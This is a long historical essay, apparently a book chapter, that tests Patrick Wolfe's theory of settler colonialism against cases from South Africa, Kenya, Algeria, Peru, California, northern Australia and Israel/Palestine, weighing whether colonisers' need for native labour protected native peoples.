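Supporters of the Act told parliament that its purpose was to separate the races. Some historians think it was meant to supply white farmers with labour and to stop Africans from buying back land they had lost in war. These aims are compatible, and different supporters probably had different ones.

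### Wolpe's argument about the reserves

The Act also barred white people from acquiring land in the reserves, which is puzzling if settlers simply wanted as much land as possible. In a 1972 article reprinted by Beinart and Dubow, the South African sociologist Harold Wolpe argued that the reserves kept wages low because they covered part of the cost of raising and supporting workers' families.

Suppose a miner's family needs £30 a year to live. If the family has no land, his wage has to cover all of it. If his wife and parents grow £12 worth of food in a reserve, the mine can pay him £18 and he will still come back next year. The family also looks after him when he is ill or old, and brings up the children who will replace him, so neither the company nor the government has to pay for pensions or much schooling. In Marxist terms, the employer pays less than the cost of "reproducing" labour,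 which means keeping workers alive and raising new ones.

In 1944 the Chamber of Mines, which represented the mining companies, told a wage commission that miners should go home after each contract, since "otherwise the subsidiary means of subsistence would disappear" and workers would settle permanently near the mines and need more money.

Wolpe saw that such a system had to be carefully balanced. If a few people, white or Black, bought up the reserves, most miners would have no land to supplement their wages. The ban on white buyers and the rule of one man, one plot helped prevent this. Reserve farming also had to produce enough to help feed families but not so much that the men could stay at home. Governments spent very little on improving this farming. In the late 1920s, an official estimated that a family of five in the Transkei, the largest reserve, earned only £4 a year from selling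 produce.

The balance did not last, because the population grew on a fixed area of land, many of the strongest workers were away, and the soil wore out. By the 1940s nearly a third of families in the Ciskei, another eastern reserve, had no land to plough. More Africans also settled in the towns, where they depended entirely on wages and organised to raise them. Wolpe interpreted apartheid, the stricter system that the National Party introduced after 1948, as an attempt to keep labour cheap by force once the reserves no longer kept it cheap. National Party governments banned strikes by Africans, tightened control over where they could live, and later forced people they called surplus into the reserves.

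Wolpe explained who gained from the reserves better than he explained their origins. He said that the Act's benefits to the mines were "possibly unintended". Beinart and Dubow describe research showing that African societies helped to create the system of migrant labour. Some chiefs whom whites had not yet conquered sent young men out to earn money for guns. Families found ways to make sure their men returned, and the men wanted to keep their claim to land. The historian Belinda Bozzoli added that the system required women to stay behind and farm, and that African men had enough authority over women to insist on this.

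Wages are also a difficulty for Wolpe's argument. The economist Francis Wilson found that Black gold miners earned no more in real terms in 1969 than in 1911, though the reserves had badly decayed by then. If reserve farming had been the main reason for low pay, pay should have risen as the farming failed. Wolpe could correctly answer that repression then kept pay low, but mining companies had also agreed since early in the century not to bid against each other for African workers. Up to half of the miners came from outside South Africa, mainly from Mozambique, and the 1913 Act did not affect how much land their families held. The reserves helped keep wages low, but employers' power over workers contributed at least as much.

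Wolpe's argument matters for Wolfe's theory because it holds that employers could lose by taking too much land. A settler society that wants to eliminate native people gains from every acre it takes and every community that breaks up. South African governments, by contrast, took most of the land but then protected the rest, where they paid chiefs and upheld customary law because functioning communities made workers cheaper.

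### Algeria and Kenya

Algeria's early decades under French rule came closer to elimination. French troops burned crops and emptied grain stores during the conquest, a campaign Schayegh calls genocidal in structure, though perhaps not in intent. War, disease and a famine in the late 1860s reduced the native population from perhaps three million in 1830 to little more than two million in 1872. It then recovered, and by 1954 Algeria had about eight and a half million Muslims and nearly a million Europeans.

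By then settlers held about 2.7 million hectares, roughly a quarter of the farmland and much of the best. They had gained part of it through confiscation, especially after a revolt in 1871. An 1873 law opened up more by applying French property rules to land that Algerian families owned jointly. A buyer could acquire one cousin's share and then ask a court to divide or auction the land, and legal fees often used up whatever the family received.

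Settlers in Algeria planted vines on a large scale after an insect pest ruined French vineyards in the 1870s. Vineyards need many workers for pruning and picking, and Algerians who had lost their land did this work. France had less need for a special labour tax because losing their land had already left many Algerians looking for work.

Whites never made up even 1 per cent of Kenya's population. In 1948 about 30,000 of them lived among more than five million Africans. But the government reserved some seven million acres for them in the highlands, including about a fifth of the colony's good farmland. Most settlers could not have worked such large estates themselves, and Africans did most of the work, although Wolfe observed that settlers like to describe their land as earned through their own work and sacrifice.

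The British introduced a hut tax in 1901 and a poll tax in 1910. In 1919 the governor told officials and chiefs to encourage men to work for settlers, and chiefs often took this as an instruction to force them. From 1920, African men had to carry a pass with their fingerprints and employment record, which made it easier to catch those who left before their contracts ended. Many Kikuyu families lived on settlers' farms as "squatters". They received a plot and grazing in return for at least 180 days of work a year.

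The same government treated the Maasai differently. They were herders who showed little interest in farm work, and their pastures lay where settlers wanted ranches. Officials moved them out of the central Rift Valley in 1904, promised them the Laikipia plateau for as long as they existed as a people, and had removed them from there too by 1913. In the model of the colonisers' choice, Kikuyu labour had a high value and Maasai labour almost none, and the government exploited the Kikuyu while displacing the Maasai within a few hundred kilometres.

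### Labour drafts and land in Spanish America

Spanish colonists were settlers too, and around 1800 the explorer Alexander von Humboldt estimated that whites made up about a fifth of Spanish America's population. In the sixteenth century the Crown rewarded conquerors with an *encomienda*, the right to collect tribute and labour from a group of Indians, but not title to their land. As epidemics killed most of the native population and left fewer people to pay tribute, colonists turned to owning estates.

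Peru's viceroy Francisco de Toledo reorganised both labour and land in the 1570s. He moved well over a million Andean people into new towns, where officials could count, tax and convert them. He also set up the *mita*, a labour draft that required communities across a large part of the highlands to send about a seventh of their adult men to the silver mines of Potosí each year, nominally some 13,500 men. The draft lasted until 1812. Resettlement took people away from many of their scattered fields, and from 1591 the Crown raised money by selling titles to land it considered vacant. Many men escaped the draft by leaving their communities for good, and some ended up working on Spanish estates.

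Landowners and mine owners therefore competed for the same people. The economist Melissa Dell has argued that the Crown discouraged large estates in the area covered by the draft, because estate owners would have kept workers from the mines. As a result, native communities there kept more of their land. As in South Africa three centuries later, a government protected some native land to maintain the supply of miners.

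### Slavery on taken land

In the southern United States, settlers took land from Native Americans and labour from enslaved Black people. The Choctaw gave up about 11 million acres in their removal treaty of 1830, most of it in Mississippi. Mississippi had about 66,000 enslaved people in 1830 and about 437,000 in 1860, when they were more than half the population. Planters often borrowed against the people they owned to buy more of the land.

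Earlier settlers in the region had enslaved Indians as well. The historian Alan Gallay estimates that English traders in Carolina bought and sold between 24,000 and 51,000 Indian captives up to 1715. They obtained most of them from Native allies and shipped many to the Caribbean or to other colonies. Because the trade supplied planters with workers and removed people from their land, enslavement could be a form of exploitation in Barbados and of elimination in Florida, where raids emptied whole districts.

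Wolfe could easily accommodate Mississippi, since he had argued that whites cast Indians and Africans in different roles. Robin D. G. Kelley, an American historian of Black political movements, thought these roles left out too much. In his essay "The Rest of Us", summarised in Verso Books' *Forum on Patrick Wolfe* (2017), Kelley objects to Wolfe's treatment of Africa as a place where Europeans mainly exploited labour. He points out that colonisers wanted African land too, and that Wolfe's account plays down Africa's settlers and overlooks the fact that Africans were native peoples with land of their own.

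Kelley draws on Cedric Robinson, a political theorist who insisted that the people on slave ships brought languages, beliefs and ways of organising with them. They too had been natives of the places they came from, so a historian who calls the Choctaw natives and enslaved Africans labour leaves out the Africans' lives before they were bought.

Kelley is right about southern Africa and Kenya, where settlers took land from the people whose labour they used. His correction about enslaved people is also fair, but the difference that interested Wolfe remains. An enslaved woman born in West Africa had lost a homeland, but she had no claim to land in Mississippi that could get in a planter's way. The Choctaw had such a claim, so the planter had reason to want them gone while keeping her for her labour. "Native" describes a relation to a particular place, and historians go wrong when they use it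 as a permanent label for some peoples but not others.

### Struggles over what settlers take

Sai Englert, a lecturer at Leiden University, rejects the idea that elimination defines settler colonies. His *Settlers, workers, and the logic of accumulation by dispossession* (2020) builds on earlier research showing that settler colonies both eliminate and exploit native people, and sometimes change from one to the other. *What is at Stake in the Study of Settler Colonialism?* (2020), a shorter statement of his argument published by Developing Economics, lists Algeria, South Africa and Mexico as settler regimes that developed mainly through exploitation and that the field has tended to ignore.

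"Accumulation by dispossession" is the geographer David Harvey's term for growing rich by taking what other people hold, rather than by profiting from paid labour. Englert argues that settlers of every class take part in this dispossession and then fight over the proceeds. Settler workers want more from their employers, but they can also gain at native people's expense, for example by keeping them out of better jobs. He finds that settler labour movements have campaigned for more exclusion far more often than for an end to colonial rule, and that the exceptions came almost entirely from communist and syndicalist groups.

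He worked this out mainly from the Zionist labour movement in Palestine, but South Africa is an even clearer example. In 1922, as the price of gold fell, the mines planned to replace about 2,000 white miners with Black workers on much lower pay. White miners struck, and some marched under a banner that called on the workers of the world to "fight and unite for a white South Africa". Some strikers attacked Black people in the streets. The government put down the revolt with artillery and aircraft, and about 200 people died. In 1924 white voters elected a coalition that included the Labour Party, and within two years it passed a law to keep Africans out of skilled mining jobs.

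Australia's white workers had already gone further in 1901, when the first federal parliament, with Labor's support, decided to deport most of the Pacific Islanders who worked on Queensland's sugar plantations, against the wishes of many planters. Humphreys, a critic of Englert's argument, points to a century of joint struggles by white and Aboriginal workers in Australia, and white trade unionists did help the Gurindji stockmen who struck in 1966. Englert replies that he never denied such joint action. That answer is reasonable if he is describing what usually happens, but his argument then depends on a count of cases that nobody has made.

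Colonists also fought over the proceeds in places that weren't settler colonies. In the 1860s, private sugar interests fought the Dutch government over who should profit from Java, and won. But Java had no large class of resident Dutch workers and small farmers who might compete with the Javanese for jobs and land. Englert's claim is more useful if we narrow it to struggles involving such a class, because it then helps explain when settlers exploit native people and when they exclude them. Employers generally want to hire native people, white workers often want to keep them out, and the result depends on which group has more power. Kenya had very few white manual workers and no movement comparable to the one on the South African goldfields. These cases fit the argument well, but they are few, and there may be exceptions.

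### Two types of colony or two tendencies

Wolfe and Veracini knew that settlers often exploited native labour, but they held that settler colonialism and colonial rule are distinct in principle even when they occur together. In a passage that Schayegh quotes, Veracini says that colonisers determined to exploit native people always also have some will to displace them, and that the two forms complement each other within an empire. He still analyses them separately because only colonial rule needs native people to remain.

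This is a sound reply to the objection that mixed cases refute a distinction. Most economies mix markets with government planning, and both concepts remain useful. But Veracini also says that the settler colonial model does not apply to Latin America, and Wolfe excluded South Africa. If every colony is a mixture, they have no good reason to leave out the places where the mixture is most visible.

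Schayegh sees exploitation and elimination as overlapping versions of one approach to native people. One of his examples is German South West Africa, now Namibia. From 1904 the German army shot Herero people who had risen against colonial rule and drove others into the desert, although the governor had warned that the colony needed them as workers and cattle breeders. A 1911 count found about 15,000 Herero, compared with a pre-war population usually estimated at up to 80,000. Colonists were left short of labour, and rules issued in 1907 made the survivors carry passes and barred them from owning land or cattle without permission.

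The killing of the Herero is strong evidence against the idea that being useful as labour keeps people safe. But we still need the distinction between replacing a population and exploiting its labour to describe how the colony changed between 1904 and 1907, and why the governor and the army disagreed. We also need it to say what separated the Kikuyu from the Maasai, since the same officials ruled both.

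Replacing native people and exploiting their labour are therefore best treated as two tendencies within a colony, which we have to assess separately for each native people, period and group of settlers. Java was close to pure exploitation and Victoria to pure replacement, so calling them types does little harm. For South Africa, Algeria, Kenya and Peru, a single label would leave out most of what happened. South Africa's reserves also show that the tendencies can depend on each other. Losing land drove people to work in the mines, where employers could pay them less because they still had some land in the reserves.

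How these colonies ended still depended partly on which tendency was stronger. In *Settler Colonialism*, the Ugandan scholar Mahmood Mamdani describes Africa as the continent where settler colonialism was defeated and America as the place where it triumphed. The settlers' need for labour explains only part of this difference. People whom settlers needed survived in large numbers and could strike, and strikes helped to end apartheid. Tens of thousands of Black workers walked out in Durban in 1973, the government began to recognise their unions in 1979, and some 300,000 miners struck in 1987. But Algerians won independence through a war, and in Kenya an armed revolt and a change of policy in London mattered more than strikes.

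Settlers' dependence on African labour may have been partly a result of their failure to displace Africans, as well as a cause of it. Beinart and Dubow's account suggests that the peoples of eastern South Africa were too numerous and resilient for settlers to replace, well before mining created a demand for their labour. Farmers had also used the San as herders and servants, but there were far fewer San, and their usefulness did not save most of their communities.

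## What happened when native labour stopped being needed

Wolfe expected native people to be in more danger once colonisers no longer needed their work. California, northern Australia, South Africa and Israel are useful places to check this, because employers or governments there learned to manage without many of the native workers they had relied on. But much else was changing at the same time, including prices, governments and the number of outsiders who wanted the land.

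### John Sutter changes his mind

John Sutter, a Swiss immigrant, founded the settlement of New Helvetia in the Sacramento Valley in 1839, when California belonged to Mexico. *Saved So Much as Possible for Labour* (Hurtado, 1982) describes how he ran it with Nisenan and Miwok workers. As late as 1847, fewer than 300 white people lived in the valley, among more than 20,000 Indians. Sutter used as many as 600 Indians to harvest the wheat. He paid his regular workers in metal discs that they could spend at his store, where a plain muslin shirt cost about two weeks' work. He sent armed men to capture others when he was short of workers, and he hired workers out to other landowners to reduce his debts.

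In 1845 he advised an overseer to punish Indian livestock thieves severely but not to wipe out the Indians. He wrote that landowners would do better if Indians were "saved so much as possible for labour".

Eleven years later, in February 1856, Sutter asked the federal superintendent of Indian affairs to move the nearby Indian groups to a reservation. His letter is printed in Hurtado (1988), *Indians in Town and Country*. The discovery of gold at his sawmill in 1848 had drawn so many immigrants that California had more than 231,000 non-Indian inhabitants by 1852. Sutter complained that Indians now expected a dollar a day in cash. He said he had stopped hiring them because he could get good white workers for a little more and did not have to watch them. But the reason he gave for moving the Indians was their behaviour. He described drunken fights and killings among them, and he feared that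 they would steal from his orchards and vineyards. He also reported that they were nearly always hungry, because settlers had cut down much of the oak woodland and driven them away from the remaining acorns, which the settlers wanted for their hogs.

Sutter asked for the Indians' removal after he had stopped employing them, which is roughly the order of events Wolfe predicted. But he also offered to keep two of the groups if the superintendent gave him control of them, and to pay them in food and clothing as he had before. Their work was still worth something to him, but less than a dollar a day. They could ask for that much partly because the new town of Marysville gave them other ways to earn money, such as carrying water for hotels and selling fish. In the worked model of the coloniser's choice, the cost of keeping them had risen just as a substitute appeared.

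### When California's Indians died

The statewide population figures fit Wolfe's prediction less well. According to UCLA's description of historian Benjamin Madley's 2016 book *An American Genocide*, the number of California Indians fell from perhaps 150,000 in 1846 to 30,000 in 1873. Most of the decline came by 1860. Estimates that Madley cites in an earlier article put the population at about 100,000 in 1849 and 35,000 in 1860.

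In 1860, however, Californians were still looking for more Indian workers. Madley (2014) shows in *Unholy Traffic in Human Blood and Souls* that the gold rush at first made Indian labour more valuable, because farmhands left for the mines and few newcomers would work for wages when they might find a fortune. California joined the United States as a free state, but an 1850 law allowed white people to hold Indian children as unpaid workers and required courts to auction the labour of Indian "vagrants" for up to four months. In 1860 the legislature extended the law to let employers keep a boy until he was 25 and an adult for ten years. Madley estimates that at least 20,000 Indians worked in some form of bondage under US rule, and thinks the practice may have peaked in 1862.

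The demand for labour itself caused deaths. In northern California, raiders killed parents to sell their children, usually for between $30 and $200. Buyers in the American South often paid hundreds of dollars for an enslaved person, and sometimes over $1,000, which gave them a financial reason to keep that person alive. Californians could replace an Indian worker cheaply. In 1849 a settler named Benjamin Kelsey took between fifty and a hundred Pomo and Wappo men to the goldfields, sold their supplies to other miners, and abandoned the men when he fell ill. Probably no more than ten of them got home.

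In Los Angeles, vineyard owners bought the labour of Indian prisoners one week at a time and paid part of the wages in brandy. The marshal then arrested the workers for drunkenness and sold them again. The Indian population there fell from 3,693 in 1850 to 219 in 1870. Disease and departures must account for some of the decline, but the weekly auctions are hard to reconcile with the idea that demand for labour kept Indians safe, because employers protect workers out of self-interest only if each one would be expensive to replace.

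Working for one group of colonists could also make Indians a target for another. Many white miners resented landowners who brought Indian workers to the diggings, which they saw as unfair competition. William Case, who arrived in 1849, said the killing of Nisenan people around Coloma had helped replace a system of "proprietors and peons" with free labour.

Madley thinks Indian bondage became politically easier to end as the economy depended on it less. By 1870 California had about 553,000 non-Indian inhabitants, and few employers would have missed the remaining Indian workers. The legislature had repealed the rules on indenture in 1863, after Abraham Lincoln's Emancipation Proclamation, and from 1873 Indians could testify against white people in all court cases. The falling value of Indian labour may therefore have brought the survivors some relief.

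Forced labour was one of several causes of the collapse. *Benjamin Madley presents on the genocide of California Indians*, USC Dornsife's report of a talk, lists disease, exposure, starvation and dislocation alongside systematic killing. In his book, Madley estimated that non-Indians killed between about 9,500 and 16,000 California Indians in these years, and he regarded this as a minimum. The higher figure is only about an eighth of the total decline, but it is a tenth of the original population, and Madley argues in detail that the killings amounted to genocide. The National Park Service quotes the state's first governor, Peter Burnett, telling the legislature in 1851 that a war of extermination would continue "until the Indian race should become extinct".

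### Where work helped

Hurtado also published a book in 1988 on how Indians survived in the northern interior of California. Parker (1995), reviewing it in *Indian Survival on the California Frontier*, reports that Hurtado found paid work helped them in the short term but weakened their families and lowered an already low birth rate. Ranches and mines took men away from their villages. An 1846 count of Indians around New Helvetia, ordered by Sutter, recorded 85 men and only 18 women among his regular workers, but nearly equal numbers of men and women in the villages that sent people only for the harvest.

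Another reviewer, Jackson (1989), thought Hurtado relied too much on low birth rates to explain the population decline. Records from the Spanish missions show reasonable numbers of births, but so many young children died that the population still shrank. Jackson suspected that the same might have happened farther north. Under either explanation, having work did not give people a good chance of raising children.

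There is better evidence from San Diego County, in the far south, that work could help native people. Carrico and Shipek's *Indian Labor In San Diego County, California, 1850-1900* describes Luiseño, Cupeño and northern Kumeyaay people who had learned Spanish and how to keep livestock through the missions. They worked as cowboys, sheep shearers, fruit cutters and servants, often while farming their own land. Gregorio Omish, a Luiseño man, recorded in his 1890s journal that he grew wheat, sold horses, picked grapes and cut firewood, depending on the season.

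Work gave these people contacts as well as money. Ranchers knew them, and their leaders hired lawyers and travelled to Washington. In 1875 the president set aside reservations for them, though often on poor land. The southern Kumeyaay had kept away from the ranches and spoke neither Spanish nor English. The government reserved land for them only after 1892, by which time smallpox and the arrival of armed settlers had reduced them from over 2,000 to about 200.

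But the Indian population of the whole county also fell, from about 10,000 in 1850 to 1,500 in 1900, a loss of 85 per cent. The Los Angeles Times' *50 Years, 135,000 Dead* (1988) puts the population of the whole state at 15,000 in 1900. If it was about 100,000 in 1849, that is also a loss of 85 per cent. The estimates are too rough to support an exact comparison, but they don't show that a larger share survived where ranchers relied on Indian labour. Work seems to have helped survivors obtain land more than it helped people stay alive.

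California's Indians had almost no political means of protecting themselves. In 1849 the delegates writing the state's constitution split twenty to twenty over a ban on Indian voting, and the chairman broke the tie in favour of the ban.

### Cattle stations without stockmen

Aboriginal people did much of the work on northern Australia's cattle stations from the late nineteenth century. Few white workers wanted to live there, and an Aboriginal stockman cost his employer little more than rations, clothes and a small wage. Many stations also fed some of the workers' relatives. Workers put up with poor pay and often miserable housing, and in return their families could usually stay on or near their own country and hold ceremonies in the wet season, when there was little work. The last massacres in the region took place in the 1920s, even though stations already relied on Aboriginal labour by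 then.

In 1965 a trade union asked the federal arbitration commission, which set minimum wages, to include Aboriginal stockmen in the Northern Territory's pay rules. The station owners argued that many of these men were not worth a full wage and would lose their jobs. In March 1966 the commission accepted that some would lose their jobs, but ruled for equal pay because it thought the same industrial law should apply to all Australians. It gave the owners until December 1968 to prepare.

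Many owners then dismissed workers and told their families to leave. In Western Australia's Kimberley region, where equal pay arrived around the same time, hundreds of people moved to camps on the edges of towns such as Fitzroy Crossing and Halls Creek. Older residents of those camps often said their troubles began with the wage decision.

Wages were only part of the cause. Trucks had already begun to replace the long cattle drives, and by helicopter, mustering that took men on horseback days could be done in hours in the 1970s. A national campaign against cattle diseases required more fencing, which also reduced the need for stockmen. Beef prices collapsed in 1974, leaving many stations short of money. Owners would probably have cut most of these jobs even at the old wages, though more slowly.

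The people who left the stations became poorer in some ways and lost daily contact with their country. Alcohol did great damage in the new camps. But no government tried to destroy them, and the Aboriginal population of the north grew. Federal welfare payments, which many Aboriginal people could not receive until the 1960s, largely took the place of station rations. Most of those families became unemployed and dependent on the state when their labour was no longer needed.

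### Why the Gurindji got land

On 23 August 1966 Vincent Lingiari, a Gurindji stockman, led about 200 workers and relatives off Wave Hill, a Northern Territory station owned by the British meat company Vestey. They wanted an immediate pay rise. The next year they settled at Wattie Creek, on land the company leased, and petitioned the government to return about 1,300 square kilometres of their country. It refused, but they stayed. In August 1975 the prime minister, Gough Whitlam, came to give them a lease over about 3,200 square kilometres, and poured a handful of soil into Lingiari's palm.

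In 1976 the Australian parliament passed a land rights law for the Northern Territory that transferred existing reserves to Aboriginal ownership and allowed traditional owners to claim vacant government land. Aboriginal people now own about half of the Territory. They began to recover land on a large scale in the same decade that their labour lost most of its value, which is a serious problem for Wolfe's prediction.

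The Gurindji could begin their campaign for land with a strike in 1966 because Wave Hill station relied on their labour, and because trade unions elsewhere understood strikes and would pay to support one. But the company kept the station going without the strikers, so the strike itself could not have won the Gurindji the land nine years later.

In 1971 the Yolngu people of Arnhem Land lost a case against a bauxite mine on their land, when a judge ruled that Australian law did not recognise their title to it. The defeat may have helped them politically, because it showed that only parliament could change the law, and Whitlam's Labor Party promised to do so.

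Aboriginal people had been able to vote in federal elections since 1962, but they were too few to decide one, so the opinion of other Australians mattered more. In a 1967 referendum, more than 90 per cent of voters agreed to let the federal parliament make laws for Aboriginal people in the states. Students, churches and unions supported the Gurindji cause, and the novelist Frank Hardy publicised it.

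Stockmen in the Kimberley, in Western Australia, lost their jobs for much the same reasons, but the state has never passed a land rights law like the one for the Northern Territory. The federal government ran the Northern Territory directly until 1978, and most of the voters it answered to lived thousands of kilometres away and had no stake in cattle. Western Australia's government controlled the state's land and had to consider its own pastoralists and miners. It introduced a land rights bill in 1985, but the upper house defeated it after a campaign by the mining industry. Aboriginal people in the Kimberley had to wait for the native title claims that became possible after the *Mabo* judgment.

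Outside opinion was therefore probably the most important protection, but it worked best where the government depended on outsiders' votes and few of those voters would lose anything. The 1976 law mostly left stations with their existing owners, and much of the land Aboriginal people could claim under it was land nobody else had wanted to farm.

### "Superfluous" people in South Africa

South African officials wrote openly about people whose labour they did not need. A 1967 government circular stated that Africans could live in white areas only while they worked there. Those who were "no longer fit for work or superfluous in the labour market" had to go to the reserves, which the government now called homelands. The circular listed old people, widows and women with dependent children among those to resettle. A deputy minister, G. F. Froneman, called workers' wives and children "superfluous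 appendages".

White farmers replaced many workers with tractors and combine harvesters, often bought with government subsidies, and wanted only a small number of full-time workers. Many had previously relied on labour tenants, African families who worked for part of the year in return for a plot and grazing. The government abolished labour tenancy district by district in the 1960s and 1970s, and farmers took back the land the tenants had used.

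In five volumes published in 1983, the Surplus People Project, a group of researchers and activists, estimated that the government and white landowners had removed about 3.5 million people since 1960, including more than 1.1 million from white farms. The total left out people whom officials had moved within the reserves.

The farm removals fit Wolfe's prediction well, but many of the others do not. More than 800,000 people, most of whom the government classified as Coloured or Indian, had to move because the Group Areas Act had assigned their neighbourhoods to another race. Many kept their jobs but had to travel farther to them. Around 600,000 others lost their homes when the government cleared African-owned land outside the reserves or redrew the reserves' borders. Some of these people supported themselves by farming, and the government wanted to move them because of where their land was.

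Conditions in the resettlement areas were often terrible. Cosmas Desmond, a Catholic priest who toured them in 1969, found families living in tents and tin huts, far from any work, and many small children dying. The population of Qwaqwa, a tiny mountain reserve, rose from about 25,000 in 1970 to more than 150,000 in 1980. But the government did not try to kill the people it called surplus, and South Africa's African population kept growing.

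One reason may be that the "superfluous" people were often relatives of workers the economy still needed. A miner's wife in Qwaqwa had no employer, but her husband could strike. By the 1980s African workers also had legal unions and support from abroad, while industry needed more skilled workers than the white population could supply. In 1986 the government repealed the pass laws, which had controlled where Africans could live and work.

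South Africans of all races could vote from 1994, and a 1997 law made it harder to evict people from farms. Even so, farmers evicted about 940,000 people in the ten years after apartheid ended, compared with about 740,000 in the ten years before, according to a 2005 estimate by Marc Wegerif and two colleagues. Many farmers were cutting jobs as subsidies and tariffs disappeared, and some feared that the new law would give people living on their farms permanent rights, so they evicted them.

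About a third of South Africans who want work still cannot find it, but the government now pays about 19 million social grants a month, mostly to children and old people. The vote gave people without jobs a share of public revenue but little power to keep their homes on other people's farms.

### Palestinian workers

In Palestine, the exclusion of Arab workers began partly as a dispute over wages, as the sociologist Gershon Shafir describes in *Land, Labor and the Origins of the Israeli-Palestinian Conflict* (1989). Jewish workers who arrived from the Russian Empire after 1904 could not live on the wages that Arab villagers accepted, because many villagers also had support from land and family. The newcomers demanded "Hebrew labour", the employment of only Jews on Jewish farms, but most plantation owners went on hiring Arabs. The workers' movement then turned to collective farms on land that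 the Jewish National Fund would never sell, so no owner could hire cheaper workers there.

Shafir argued that this produced a separate Jewish economy that could grow without Arab labour. During the war of 1947 to 1949, about 750,000 Palestinians fled or were driven out of what became Israel, which then prevented nearly all of them from returning. The separate economy cannot explain this by itself, since the fighting began after Arab leaders had rejected a United Nations plan to divide the country, and the armies of neighbouring states later joined it. But the new state could manage without the labour of the people who had gone, which made it easier to keep them out.

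Israel's conquest of the West Bank and Gaza in 1967 reversed the pattern. By the late 1980s more than 100,000 Palestinians from these territories, over a third of all employed people living there, worked in Israel, mainly in construction and farming. A Palestinian uprising began in 1987, and after a series of deadly attacks on Israelis the government closed its borders with the territories in March 1993. Far fewer Palestinians could enter from then on. Israeli employers recruited workers from countries such as Romania and Thailand, and the number of foreign workers with permits rose from under 10,000 to about 100,000 within a few years.

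The Israeli government restricted Palestinian labour for security reasons while employers still needed it, and employers found substitutes afterwards. The government loosened the restrictions in calmer periods. By September 2023, roughly 170,000 Palestinians worked in Israel or in Israeli settlements, though only about 18,000 of them came from Gaza.

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, which ruled Gaza, led an attack on Israel that killed about 1,200 people and took some 250 hostages. Israel cancelled the permits of workers from Gaza and suspended nearly all of those from the West Bank, where unemployment rose from about 13 per cent to more than 30 per cent. Building companies wanted their workers back, and security officials favoured letting some return, partly because they thought mass unemployment was dangerous. The cabinet refused and recruited more workers from India and elsewhere. Two years later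 most of the permits were still suspended. As in the days of Hebrew labour, Israel was accepting economic harm to avoid employing people who were available and wanted to work.

The war that followed devastated Gaza. By the end of 2025 the territory's health ministry had counted more than 70,000 dead, without distinguishing civilians from fighters. A United Nations commission of inquiry concluded in September 2025 that Israel was committing genocide, a finding Israel rejects.

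In 2006, Wolfe called Israel's declining need for Palestinian workers ominous. The greatest destruction later came in Gaza, the territory whose workers Israel needed least, but there is no good evidence that this low dependence caused the war. Hamas governed Gaza and launched its attack from there, which is enough to explain why Israel fought the war there and not in the West Bank. Israel's low dependence on Gaza's workers may have made the war less costly for the Israeli economy.

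A fifth of Israel's population is Arab, and most of that group are Palestinian citizens of Israel. These citizens can vote, and they work throughout the economy and make up a large share of its doctors and pharmacists. They face discrimination in land and housing but are much safer than people in Gaza. Because they have both jobs and votes, we cannot tell from their situation which protects them more.

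### Whether Zionism was settler colonialism

Scholars disagree about whether Zionism belongs in this comparison. Those who call it settler colonialism point out that early Zionists described their work as colonisation. The movement brought in people from abroad to build a separate society, reserved land and jobs for them, and founded a state from which most of the native Arab population had gone. After 1967, Israel settled its citizens in the West Bank. Rashid Khalidi, a Palestinian-American historian, considers Zionism both a national movement and a settler colonial one.

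Ilan Troen, an Israeli historian, argues that Zionism returned a displaced people to the country where it originated. Jews had kept a continuous presence there, and most who came later were not looking for markets or raw materials for an empire. Many were refugees with no home country to go back to, including Holocaust survivors and hundreds of thousands of Jews from Arab countries.

The American critic Adam Kirsch attacks the theory more broadly in *On Settler Colonialism* (2024). He thinks it encourages people to see whole societies as permanently guilty, and that it fits Israel badly. The Ottoman and British authorities often restricted Jewish immigration, and two peoples of similar size now live between the Jordan River and the Mediterranean, whereas settlers in Australia and North America vastly outnumber Indigenous people. The political philosopher Michael Walzer agreed with much of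 this, but complained that Kirsch had not admitted how well the theory fits the West Bank settlements.

Derek Penslar, a historian at Harvard, accepts that Zionism has much in common with settler colonialism. But he also compares it with nationalist movements against colonial rule, because European Jews were a minority whom governments had tried to control and reform.

The dispute is partly about what the term should mean. Khalidi's view makes sense if the term describes what newcomers do to an existing society, since refugees and people returning to an ancestral home can then be settlers too. If it implies that settlers are foreigners with no claim to the country, Troen is right that it leaves out something essential. Shafir's account of the labour market does not depend on the definition, because it explains how a group of immigrant workers excluded cheaper competitors, whatever right the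 immigrants had to be there.

### What four cases can establish

The four cases show that Wolfe's claim does not always hold. Demand for native people's labour did not keep them safe in Los Angeles in the 1850s, and Aboriginal people in the Northern Territory gained land in the 1970s while their labour was losing its value. Both examples are consistent with a weaker version of the claim, that being needed usually helps.

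Documents from the people who made the decisions are better evidence for that weaker claim than population figures. South Africa's circular made people's right to stay depend on their jobs, so losing their value as workers was plainly part of the reason for removing them. Sutter's letter is weaker evidence. He said he had stopped hiring Indians because of the price of labour and wanted them removed because of their behaviour, though he offered to keep some of them if they would work for food and clothing. We cannot tell from these documents how much worse off people became as a result, since Sutter's neighbours were already hungry and South Africa's government was also moving people for other reasons.

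The four cases are also a biased sample, because each is well known for a dramatic conflict, and places where native workers lost their jobs without such a conflict attract less attention. In New Zealand, for example, many Maori lost work in forestry, railways and meat processing when the government reformed the economy in the 1980s, and about a quarter of the Maori workforce was unemployed by 1992. In the same period the government began to investigate land seizures going back to 1840, and later paid compensation and returned some land. A study that included more places like this might find that losing jobs made little difference to whether people kept their land.

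The effects of losing work are also hard to separate from the effects of whatever replaced the workers. The immigrants who made Indian workers dispensable in California wanted the land for themselves, carried diseases and elected the legislature. Replacing workers with helicopters on cattle stations or machines on South African farms brought in no such settlers, although the South African farm owners wanted their tenants' plots. Foreign builders in Israel come on temporary visas and cannot vote there. California, the only one of the four cases where settlers did most of the replacing, had by far the greatest proportional loss of native life. We would expect this if competition for land matters more than the loss of work, but it is only one case, and also the earliest, from a time when Indians had no vote and little protection from disease.

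## The two models applied to present-day capitalism and data

In the 2010s Wolfe and Veracini began to apply the settler-colonial model to countries that had never been settler colonies. They were thinking of people whom modern economies no longer need as workers. Other writers have compared technology companies to colonisers who profit from the people they rule.

### Profit without a workforce to maintain

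Veracini set out his claim of "accumulation without reproduction" in the journal *Rethinking Marxism* in 2019. "Reproduction" here means, as in Wolpe's argument about the South African reserves, keeping workers alive and raising new ones. An employer who will need workers next year has some reason to want them to have enough to eat. Veracini thinks that capital can now grow in ways that don't depend on this, for example through privatisation and finance, and that people whom nobody needs to employ then face exclusion or containment. In a passage that Davies quotes, he calls this kind of dispossession "analogous" to what Indigenous peoples have faced from settlers, though he doesn't claim that anyone is arriving to settle.

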